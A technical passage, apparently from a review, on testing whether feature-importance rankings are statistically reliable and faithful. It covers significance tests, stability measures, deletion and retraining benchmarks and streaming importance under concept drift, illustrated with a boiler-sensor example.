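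Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid much of this loss of power by testing only the top of the ranking. Their method first tests whether the leading input truly scores highest, accounting for the fact that the analyst chose it because it came first. If that test passes, the method tests the second input against those below it, and so on until a test fails. With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranks confirmed before then are correct.

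When all the scores have the same standard error s, the test for first place reduces to a two-sided comparison of the top two, whatever the number of inputs. For scores of 5 and 2 with s = 1, the gap is 3/√2 = 2.1 standard errors and the p-value is 0.03. The theory assumes that the scores are independent. Scores from the same hours usually aren't, but Goldwasser and Hooker report that the method remained valid and somewhat cautious in their experiments. They also warn against adding samples until the ranking looks significant, since repeated checking produces extra false positives, and they provide a sequential test for analysts who want to check as they add samples.

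Comparing many regimes also requires a correction. Six regimes form 15 pairs. If no pair truly differs and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 54%. Dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a threshold of 0.0033. Reaching it takes at least 299 shuffles, since the smallest p-value possible with 200 is 0.005.

### Showing that two inputs swapped places

A significant difference between two rankings doesn't show which inputs moved. To establish that the thermometer and gauge swapped places, the engineer must show that the thermometer scores significantly higher than the gauge at half load and significantly lower at full load.

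In the earlier example with a wider spread of pressure, the thermometer led the gauge by 6 at half load, and the gauge led by 10 at full load. With 100 hours at each load, normally distributed inputs and an original squared error of 1, the standard errors of these gaps are about 1.3 and 3.0. Both gaps are more than three standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

With 20 hours at each load, the gaps are only about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors from zero. The second is below the 1.64 that a one-sided 5% test requires. The gap changes by 16 between the two loads, which is still 2.2 standard errors. The engineer could conclude that the load affects the two scores differently, but not that it reverses their order.

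### Repeated explanations of one model

Shapley values add another source of chance because most methods estimate them from random samples. Hwang and colleagues call the resulting disagreement "explanation multiplicity". They explained the same predictions from one model five times, each time taking the replacement values from a different set of 100 background samples.

On a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs, a neural network's top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked input stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs. Varying the training seed instead of the background usually caused more disagreement on small datasets and less on large ones.

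Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement with baselines from random models and found that how serious it looked depended on the measure. For rankings, the baseline came from random variations of one shared order, with larger departures less likely. Almost none of the distances between the raw scores exceeded their baseline, but on the credit data 49% of the comparisons for the same network exceeded the baseline for the top three inputs. Near-ties would produce this pattern, because small changes in the scores would then be enough to reorder the list. The baselines depend on parameters that the researchers chose, so comparing results with them is not a significance test.

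Replacing the random background with a clustered summary made the results more repeatable, but they still differed from those obtained with all the training data. On the credit data, between 78% and 90% of the cluster-based explanations differed from the full-data explanations by more than the top-three baseline. A fixed set of replacement values can therefore make a ranking look reliable by producing the same deviation every time.

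The same problem can make a difference between rankings look like an effect of the operating regime. If the engineer uses one set of replacement values for every half-load hour and another for every full-load hour, averaging over more hours doesn't remove the effect of the particular values in each set. Repeating the calculation with several sets for each load would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of set.

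Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking its order is reliable. They run an attribution method 50 times on the same prediction and estimate the distribution of each input's scores. The separability of two inputs with score distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top inputs among which every pair has a separability above a threshold, which they set at 0.9. For two normal distributions with equal spread, this threshold requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. A single run would then reverse the pair about 3% of the time.

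Conti and colleagues tested 50 predictions from each of four datasets. SHAP was generally more k-stable than LIME. For a random forest on heart-disease data, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's in 74% of cases, while LIME's was at least as large as SHAP's in 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores across runs and reached the maximum separability. They point out that a method that always returned the same arbitrary scores would also reach this maximum.

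A group of top-ranked inputs can be stable even if the order within it isn't. On data about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six inputs were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for its top four. Reporting the six as a group would be more reliable than choosing four of them.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, include stability in the score itself. They resample the data, retrain the model and add up the sizes of each input's SHAP values, then repeat this many times. The score is

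RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the input scores zero, m is the median of its other scores and s is the standard deviation over all runs. In a simulation with 600 samples and 1,000 inputs, only ten of the inputs carried information. RoSHAP placed eight of them in its top 12, with either 1,000 runs or ten. A single SHAP run placed four there and ranked the strongest 669th, with a score of zero. But that input never scored zero in any of the 1,000 retrained models, so the single run was very untypical and probably exaggerates the benefit.

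RoSHAP is also hard to compare across regimes because it combines the size of a score with its variability. An input with a median score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 has a RoSHAP value of 50, and one with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 has a value of 64. If the second input's standard deviation doubles in a noisier regime, its RoSHAP value falls to 32 and the order reverses, though neither median has changed. An engineer comparing loads would learn more from seeing the medians and standard deviations separately.

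### Different models of the same data

In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) compared 21 models of a small dataset of 96 experiments. Electrospinning uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres, and the models predicted the fibre diameter from four settings. The average Spearman correlation between two models' SHAP rankings was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues call moderate agreement.

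All 21 models ranked the concentration of the solution first. If they had ranked the other three settings in random order, the expected correlation would have been 0.6, so the observed agreement comes entirely from the shared first place. The reported top-three overlap of 0.778 is also the value expected from random order below first place, if it measures the share of inputs in common.

The published means and standard deviations of the ranks are enough to work out how many models gave each setting each rank:

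| Setting | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to the collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

The lower ranks still followed a pattern. Most models put the distance third and disagreed about whether flow rate or voltage came second. If a laboratory trained one type of model on one polymer and another type on a second polymer, flow rate and voltage could easily swap places even if the polymers behaved the same way. Some of the disagreement may also come from poor models, since the neural networks predicted less accurately than the tree ensembles.

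Strong correlation between inputs makes such swaps more likely. In Caraker and colleagues' tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants whom the models rejected, the main reason given would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

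Correlation between two inputs doesn't by itself make their ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 real loans, three pairs of inputs were correlated and none was unstable, because one input in each pair was clearly more important. The applicant's age, for example, contributed three times as much as the length of their credit history.

Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of this increase is expected, because datasets with more inputs have more pairs, and a dataset was counted if even one pair was unstable.

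### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues also prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places input j above input k whenever j has the higher score in that model. This is a narrower meaning than predicting what happens when the inputs are in fact lost.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
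- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

Suppose one boiler model relies more on thermometer A and another relies more on thermometer B. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second model. But to be faithful to that model, the ranking has to put B first. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

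The proof requires only two models in which inputs A and B rank in opposite orders. Collinearity (strong correlation between inputs) matters because it makes such models likely. If swapping A and B leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, an engineer can take any model in which A ranks higher and swap the roles of the two inputs. The new model is exactly as accurate, but B ranks higher. If A and B are merely correlated, as in the loan data, the same input may still rank higher in every good model.

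Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and reporting ties. They average each input's SHAP score over many separately trained models, a procedure they call DASH. As more models are added, the averages for interchangeable inputs approach the same value, and the averages for inputs with a small true difference end up in the correct order. Getting that order wrong at most 5% of the time requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference between two inputs and σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the gap between their scores.

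For the tumour perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. Averaging 25 models lowered the reversal rate only from 45% to 30%. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones.

In practice two averages are never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error over M models and treat a result Z below 1.96 as a tie. They take a larger value to mean that the order is reliable, but it can show only that one input matters more on average. By their own formula, a single model reverses the order with probability Φ(−Z/√M), which is 35% for Z = 1.96 and M = 25.

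An engineer preparing for sensor failures in one finished model can accept an unstable ranking instead, because ranking the thermometers as tied would hide which one that model uses.

The argument also applies when a fixed model operates in different regimes. If the model relies more on the thermometer at half load and more on the gauge at full load, no complete ranking can be faithful at both loads. A tie would be a poor solution because each load has a clear order that the engineer can report separately.

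### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues use a range, which they call model class reliance, to describe how much good models differ in their reliance on each input. They take all the models of a given type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. For each input, the range runs from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set, where model reliance is the loss after shuffling that input divided by the original loss.

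Take the earlier boiler with two identical thermometers and a flow meter, in which temperature explains 4 units of variance, flow explains 1 and 1 is unpredictable. A linear model can give thermometer A any share w of the total weight on temperature and B the rest, without changing its predictions. Shuffling A raises the error from 1 to 1 + 8w². If negative weights aren't allowed, the ranges for the best possible models are:

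| Input | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer A | 1 | 9 |
| Thermometer B | 1 | 9 |
| Flow meter | 3 | 3 |
| Both thermometers together | 9 | 9 |

The flow meter ranks above thermometer A in some of the best models and below it in others. The two thermometers as a group rank above the flow meter in all of them, so this conclusion doesn't depend on which of them the engineer trained. Allowing slightly worse models widens the ranges of reliance. With ε = 0.1, the flow meter's reliance runs from about 2.2 to 3.4.

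The range also helps when the model can't be inspected. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They trained flexible models to reproduce its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, and computed how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that neither these inputs nor their possible proxies were likely the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

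Unlike the rate of reversals between seeds, the range does not measure how often training produces each model, and it may include models that no ordinary training run would find. It is also hard to compute, and computing it for neural networks was still an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

Computing the range for each regime can show whether the choice of model could explain a change in the ranking. Suppose thermometer B becomes noisy at full load while A stays exact. The best model at full load then uses only A, whose reliance is 9, so A ranks above the flow meter. At half load, A's range is still 1 to 9, so A could rank above or below the flow meter. If the engineer retrains between the loads and A rises above the flow meter, the noise in B may be the cause, but a second training run at half load could have produced the same change.

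## Checking a ranking against the actual loss of inputs

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, listing the boiler's instruments by serial number gives the same order every day and after every training run, but that order has nothing to do with the model. An engineer can check a ranking by removing inputs in the ranked order and seeing how the predictions change. This tests the ranking's faithfulness, which is how well it predicts what happens to the model when the inputs are actually lost.

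### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two usual tests, called deletion and insertion. In deletion, the analyst removes an image's pixels in order, most important first, and records the probability the classifier gives to the class it originally predicted. If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. In insertion, the analyst starts with an image stripped of detail and adds the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability rise quickly, so the area is large.

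Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values in their deletion and insertion tests. They set deleted pixels to a constant, because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the picture, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval patch that may look like a balloon.

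Which ranking is better can depend on whether the rankings are tested by deletion or insertion. Suppose an alarm model receives readings from two leak detectors, A and B, and a pressure gauge. During a leak, its output is 0.9. The gauge contributes 0.3, and the detectors together contribute 0.6 as long as at least one works.

| Order | Output after each deletion | Average | Output after each insertion | Average |
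|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, gauge | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A, gauge, B | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gauge, A, B | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |

The order A, gauge, B has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Inserting the first two inputs restores the full output, but when inputs are deleted in the same order, detector B keeps the output high until the last deletion. The insertion score is more useful to an engineer who can keep only two instruments, and the deletion score to one who wants to know which failures would silence the alarm.

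Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that many tests of faithfulness can conflict. They compare three tests, which check whether the chosen inputs alone preserve the output, whether removing them lowers it, and whether the scores predict how far the output moves when the inputs change. Any two of these tests can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They conclude that an analyst has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's purpose, such as telling a rejected loan applicant the main reasons for the refusal.

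Insertion also tests the bottom of a ranking. With the same replacement value, adding inputs from the top down produces the same altered pictures as removing them from the bottom up, so the two curves contain the same information, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion from the top because its first steps stay close to the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank picture.

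For language models, comparing attribution methods can be unfair if one removes more information than another at the same step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing the methods.

### Comparison with a random order

A steep deletion curve is weak evidence by itself that a ranking is correct. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight regions of a picture. At first, removing random pixels lowered the classifier's output faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

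Random pixels are scattered, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form connected regions, and scattered holes seem to disturb the network more. To separate the effect of scatter from that of the pixels' content, Wang and Wang removed random pixels from within Grad-CAM's top region. The output fell faster than with either fully random removal or removal in Grad-CAM's order, so both content and scatter mattered. A fair random control should therefore remove patches of the same size and shape as the ranking does.

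### Removal followed by retraining

Part of the performance drop in a deletion test can come from extrapolation, because the model is tested on altered inputs unlike those it was trained on. ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by training new models on the altered data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ranked the pixels of every training and test picture and replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90% of the pixels. They then trained five networks from scratch at each level. A better ranking should produce a larger fall in accuracy.

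On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.7% of the time. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues also created data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly even though the first inputs removed were useless, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

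On the photographs, three common gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, did no better under ROAR than a random order. Two methods that compute the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture did much better. One averages the squares of these gradients, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR tests whether a ranking identifies information that a new model can't recover from the remaining inputs. It doesn't directly test the original model, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) argues that changing the set-up can give misleading results. Like leave-one-out retraining, ROAR is more useful for choosing the next model's instruments than for predicting which instrument failure would hurt the current model.

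Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, propose a compromise that takes less computation. They train the network once, on data that include pictures with randomly blanked pixels and squares, so that such gaps are not new to it when the test begins. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 74.7%.

It also changed which methods looked best. The score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. On photographs of food, integrated gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7, overtaking the method that averages squared gradients, which stayed at about 31.

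An engineer who expects sensors to fail may want to train her model this way in any case. The test would then apply to the model she actually uses.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the shape and position of the blanked areas. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good ranking puts the object's pixels first, so the analyst blanks an area on the left of some pictures and on the right of others. A retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the ranking scores poorly.

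Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from one attribution method, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where the four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern.

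The table shows how far two versions of the test agreed on the order of eight attribution methods.

| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | ROAD's infill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

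Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the results any more, which cut the time for testing one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. However, better agreement doesn't prove that the order is right, and neighbouring pixels can restore some of the information that the analyst wanted to remove.

The mask carries no information if the engineer removes the same instruments in every hour. But if she ranks the instruments separately for each hour, she might remove the thermometer mostly at full load, and a retrained model could then take a missing temperature as a sign of full load.

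### Painting in another object

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) replace the top-ranked pixels with something the classifier should recognise:

1. Find the class that the classifier considers second most likely.
2. Mask between 10% and 50% of the picture, starting with the top-ranked patches.
3. Have an image generator paint the second class into the gap.
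4. Check whether the classifier switches to that class. If it doesn't, the score is zero.
5. If it does, compute a new importance map for the second class. The score is the share of its top pixels that lie in the painted area or already ranked high for that class.

Requiring a switch to one particular class rules out many accidental changes. When Cohen and colleagues deleted or blurred random pixels, the classifier often switched to an unrelated class even though most of the picture was still visible.

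One paper measured how well each test separates real attribution methods from a random order, with higher scores meaning clearer separation. For an older image classifier, inpainting scored 0.55 and blurring, the best of the simpler tests, scored 0.42. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, blurring scored slightly higher than inpainting, at 0.59 against 0.57. In a study with 22 participants, most preferred the attribution maps that did best under inpainting. This shows that the maps look convincing, but a convincing map may not match what the classifier uses.

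The fifth step is partly circular because it relies on maps from the method under test. The result also depends on the generator, which could reliably draw only 661 of the classes for two of the networks. Cohen and colleagues masked no more than half the picture because larger gaps often let the generator add a second object. It may sometimes do the same in smaller gaps, and the classifier could then switch its prediction even if the ranking is poor.

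### Testing a ranking with the method that produced it

Occlusion and deletion curves both blank inputs. If they use the same replacement value and measure the same output, the input that occlusion ranks first is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, so the first step of the curve doesn't test the ranking. Later steps test only whether effects measured one at a time still hold when several inputs are missing.

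An analyst could search for the order of removing inputs that gives the steepest deletion curve and present that order as the explanation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* describes this best-case order as a valid explanation in its own right, related to occlusion.

Møller and colleagues do something similar with a network. They train it to produce rankings with good insertion and deletion curves, then score it on those same measures. It came first on three of four classifiers and fifth on the other. On one classifier, its lead over the method from *RISE* was 0.199 when zeros replaced the missing pixels, but only 0.063 with blurring. They had used both replacements in training, so neither result tests the network on an unseen replacement.

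The circularity is harmless if the replacement matches the real fault, such as the 230 degrees the control system uses for a failed thermometer, but the result applies only to that fault. To learn whether the ranking holds more widely, the engineer can repeat the test with shuffled readings or, better, with records of real sensor failures.

### Turbofan engines

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these checks to C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines that run until they fail. The models use the last 30 cycles of sensor readings to predict how many more cycles an engine will last, up to a limit of 125. The attribution methods rank cells, each of which is one sensor's reading in one cycle.

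One study compared three methods on 40 test engines that all ran under one operating condition. Two of the methods, occlusion and integrated gradients, explained an LSTM. Occlusion set three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero and recorded the change in the prediction, while integrated gradients used zeros as its reference. The third method used the attention weights of a Transformer. The two models were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 15.5 and 16.1 cycles.

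| Check | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Distance from the original prediction with only the top 20% inserted | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation under 5% input noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation between two training seeds | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not measured |

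Noise barely changed the rankings from attention, integrated gradients and occlusion, yet deleting attention's top-ranked cells moved the prediction only about a third as far as deleting those of the other two methods. An engineer who tested only with noise would have had no reason to doubt attention's ranking. The integrated gradients and occlusion rankings, though stable under noise, changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues retrained the LSTM.

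Part of attention's deficit may come from how the methods were compared. The attention weights come from a different model, so the gap could reflect the model as well as the method. They also give every sensor in a cycle the same score, so deleting the top 20% of cells means deleting all the sensors in six of the 30 cycles, while the other methods can pick out individual sensors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention weights shouldn't be used to name a sensor. They didn't test a random order, so it is unclear how much of the 12.6 cycles would have resulted from deleting cells at random.

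They then trained one LSTM on each of two datasets with six operating conditions.

| Dataset | Typical error | Integrated gradients, top 20% deleted | Occlusion, top 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD002 | 17.9 cycles | 41.5 cycles | 60.8 cycles |
| FD004 | 20.4 cycles | 35.1 cycles | 51.6 cycles |

Occlusion led clearly on both, whereas the two methods had been nearly level under one condition. But the deletion test replaces cells with zeros, as occlusion does, which favours occlusion. Because the readings are standardised, each zero is an average over all six conditions, so some of the larger movement may come from misleading replacement values.

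These results come from one training seed and 20 engines per dataset. Nguyen and colleagues compared attribution methods but didn't rank the sensors separately for each operating condition, so their study can't show whether the most important sensor changes with the condition.

### A grid across operating regimes

A deletion test can answer that question if the engineer ranks the inputs in one regime and removes them in another:

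1. Keep one trained model and split each regime's data into two parts, one for ranking and one for testing.
2. Rank the inputs separately in each regime.
3. Take the test data from regime B, remove the top inputs from regime A's ranking, and record the rise in error.
4. Do the same with regime B's own ranking and with many random orders.
5. Exchange the regimes and repeat.

Within each test regime, the comparison should use the same samples and replacement values for every ranking. Otherwise, a difference between rankings could come from the removal method.

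The numbers below are invented. They show the rise in average squared error after the engineer removes three of a boiler model's twelve inputs.

| Source of the ranking | Removed at half load | Removed at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Half load | 10 | 11 |
| Full load | 8 | 20 |
| Random order, average | 3 | 8 |

The rankings are best compared within each column. At full load, removing the inputs that ranked highest there adds 20 to the error, and removing three at random adds 8. Removing the inputs that ranked highest at half load adds 11, a quarter of the way from 8 to 20. At half load, removing the inputs that ranked highest at full load adds 8, which is 71% of the way from the random result of 3 to the half-load ranking's 10. The half-load ranking is thus a poor guide at full load, while the full-load ranking is a fairly good guide at half load. A rank correlation can't reveal this asymmetry,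 because it is the same in both directions.

Removing any inputs does more damage at full load than at half load (see the random row). So although the half-load ranking in the first row adds 11 at full load and only 10 at half load, that doesn't mean it works better at full load, the regime it didn't come from.

The grid can also show that a change in ranking is harmless. If two rankings differ only in how they order inputs with similar effects, their correlation may be low even though each works well in the other regime.

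A regime's own ranking isn't always the best one for it. If two identical thermometers rank last when instruments are removed one at a time, a random order that happens to remove both may do more damage. A transferred ranking that beats the regime's own is therefore a sign of redundant inputs or noisy scores. The engineer can check for noise by repeating the calculation on resampled blocks of test data. She can also vary the number of inputs she removes, since two rankings may have the same top three and differ further down.

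If the models are adapted to each regime, the engineer should test both rankings on each model. The REACH experiment on radio receivers came close to this by retraining on inputs that ranked high across several channel types.

### Guarantees for a chosen set of inputs

Deletion tests remove inputs in one order, so they leave most combinations untried. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for a chosen set of inputs, such as the top quarter of a ranking. The guarantee concerns whether the model's prediction from this set alone, with everything else masked, changes when a few more inputs are unmasked.

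In one example, a classifier recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME had selected. Adding three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef".

A set is hard-stable at radius r if no addition of up to r inputs changes the prediction. Soft stability instead measures how often the prediction survives:

τᵣ = P[prediction from S and T together = prediction from S alone]

Here S is the chosen set, and T is a random choice from all the sets of at most r other inputs. A rate of 1 means that S is hard-stable. The average mostly reflects the larger choices of T, because there are far more of them. If S contains 49 of a picture's 196 patches and r is 2, over 98% of the possible choices of T contain two patches.

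The analyst estimates τᵣ by trying N random additions and counting how often the prediction stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true rate if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, she needs to test 738 additions, whatever the number of inputs or the type of model. If she only needs to confirm, with the same confidence, that at most 5% of additions change the prediction, 59 are enough if none of them changes it. This doesn't prove hard stability, because a rare addition could still change the prediction.

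On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP produced more stable sets than the gradient-based methods, and all the methods produced more stable sets than random selection. On a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart.

A stable set isn't necessarily faithful, because the definition of stability compares predictions from masked inputs with each other, not with the prediction from the full input. Suppose a classifier labels the full picture "turtle" but labels the chosen patches "coral reef". If the label stays "coral reef" under the additions the definition covers, the set is still stable. The analyst therefore has to check separately that the set reproduces the original prediction. The guarantee also covers only additions, so it can't be used to predict what happens when an instrument in the set fails, and it doesn't rank the inputs within the set.

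It also applies to a single sample. To compare half load with full load, the engineer would have to estimate the rate for many hours at each load. Because the boiler model predicts a number, she would also have to decide how far the prediction can move before it counts as changed, and use the same tolerance at both loads.

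## Following a ranking as conditions drift

An engineer can test a half-load ranking at full load only if she knows which hours belong to which load. Often nobody has recorded this, or the conditions change too gradually to label, as when scale builds up in the boiler's pipes, the fuel varies, or a thermometer ages. She then needs scores she can update while the boiler runs, and she may have to identify the operating regimes herself.

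The usual term for such changes is concept drift. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) defines it as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and target, and "real drift" as a change in how the target depends on the inputs.

### Permutation importance one sample at a time

Ordinary permutation importance needs a complete dataset to shuffle. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, draw replacement values from a reservoir instead, which is a small store of past samples. For each input, the method works as follows:

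1. When a new sample arrives, run the model on it and record the loss.
2. Pick a random sample from the reservoir, copy its value of the input into the new sample, and record the loss again.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second to get sₜ, the input's score for the sample at time t.
4. Blend sₜ into the running score.
5. Put the new sample into the reservoir in place of a randomly chosen old one. If the model learns continuously, update it as well.

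The formula for step 4 is

Sₜ = (1 − α)Sₜ₋₁ + αsₜ

where α lies between 0 and 1. This is exponential smoothing: the weight of each sample shrinks by a factor of 1 − α whenever a new one arrives.

A larger α makes the running score faster to react but noisier. In the earlier example with a wider spread of pressure, the thermometer scored 8 at both loads, while the gauge scored 2 at half load and 18 at full load. The table shows how long the gauge's expected running score takes to overtake the thermometer's after a switch to full load. It also shows how much the gap between the two running scores fluctuates at half load, where the true gap is 6.

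| α | Roughly equivalent window | Hours until the gauge leads | Standard deviation of the gap at half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 hours | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 199 hours | 47 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 hours | 470 | 0.3 |

Chance alone will sometimes reverse the order when α = 0.1. With α = 0.001, a real reversal takes almost three weeks to appear, and if the boiler changes load every day, the ranking from the running scores approaches one pooled across loads. Fumagalli and colleagues found α values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments.

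The delays in the table are for a reservoir that already holds full-load readings. In a reservoir of 100 samples, half the readings would still be from half load 69 hours after the switch.

### Swapped inputs and electricity prices

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic stream of 20,000 loan applications, with a random forest that kept learning. Halfway through, they swapped the values of age and education, the two inputs that decided the loans, with those of salary and car, which were unimportant. The forest adapted, and the running scores followed the change in importance. In another run, they changed the approval rule instead of the inputs.

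They also used 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market, where the model predicts whether the price will rise or fall. After 20,000 records, they swapped the most important input with a randomly chosen one.

In each case they compared the reservoir described above, which favours recent samples, with one in which every past sample is equally likely to appear. They measured error against ordinary permutation importance, recomputed at intervals, by scaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and adding up the differences over all inputs. The table gives median errors after the change, with α = 0.001.

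| Change | All past samples equally likely | Recent samples favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, new approval rule | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Loans, two pairs of inputs swapped | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Electricity, sudden swap | 0.353 | 0.037 |
| Electricity, gradual swap | 0.321 | 0.037 |

The choice of reservoir hardly mattered when only the approval rule changed, because old input values were still typical. After a swap, old values could lie far outside an input's current range, so the score partly measured the model's response to impossible readings. An analyst using the first kind of reservoir could mistake this effect of the removal method for a change in the model. The swaps were also drastic, so they show that the method can follow a large change but are weak evidence about inputs with nearly equal scores.

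Because the model kept learning in these experiments, the data and the model changed together. Running a frozen copy of the model on the same stream would separate their effects on the ranking.

### Later incremental methods

*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to Shapley values. For each new sample, it adds the inputs in a random order, records how much each one lowers the loss, and smooths the results with the same formula. On the electricity data, it ranked the inputs much as iPFI did. One input, the price in neighbouring Victoria, has no values in roughly the first 20,000 records. Both methods revealed that the model changed after the values appeared, which a plot of the model's accuracy alone would not have shown.

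An alternative to iSAGE is to recompute SAGE values over a sliding window of recent samples. To compare the two methods, Muschalik and colleagues joined data streams end to end, each with a fixed model and known SAGE values. When changes were frequent and the window held 1,000 samples, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for the window, although the window used 20 times as many model runs. When changes were rare, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. The window method gives outdated samples the same weight as new ones and runs the current model on them. However, it sometimes reached the correct values sooner than iSAGE.

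They also simulated a network of water-pressure sensors and trained an autoencoder on the readings as they arrived. When a sensor failed, its share of the reconstruction error made it easy to identify.

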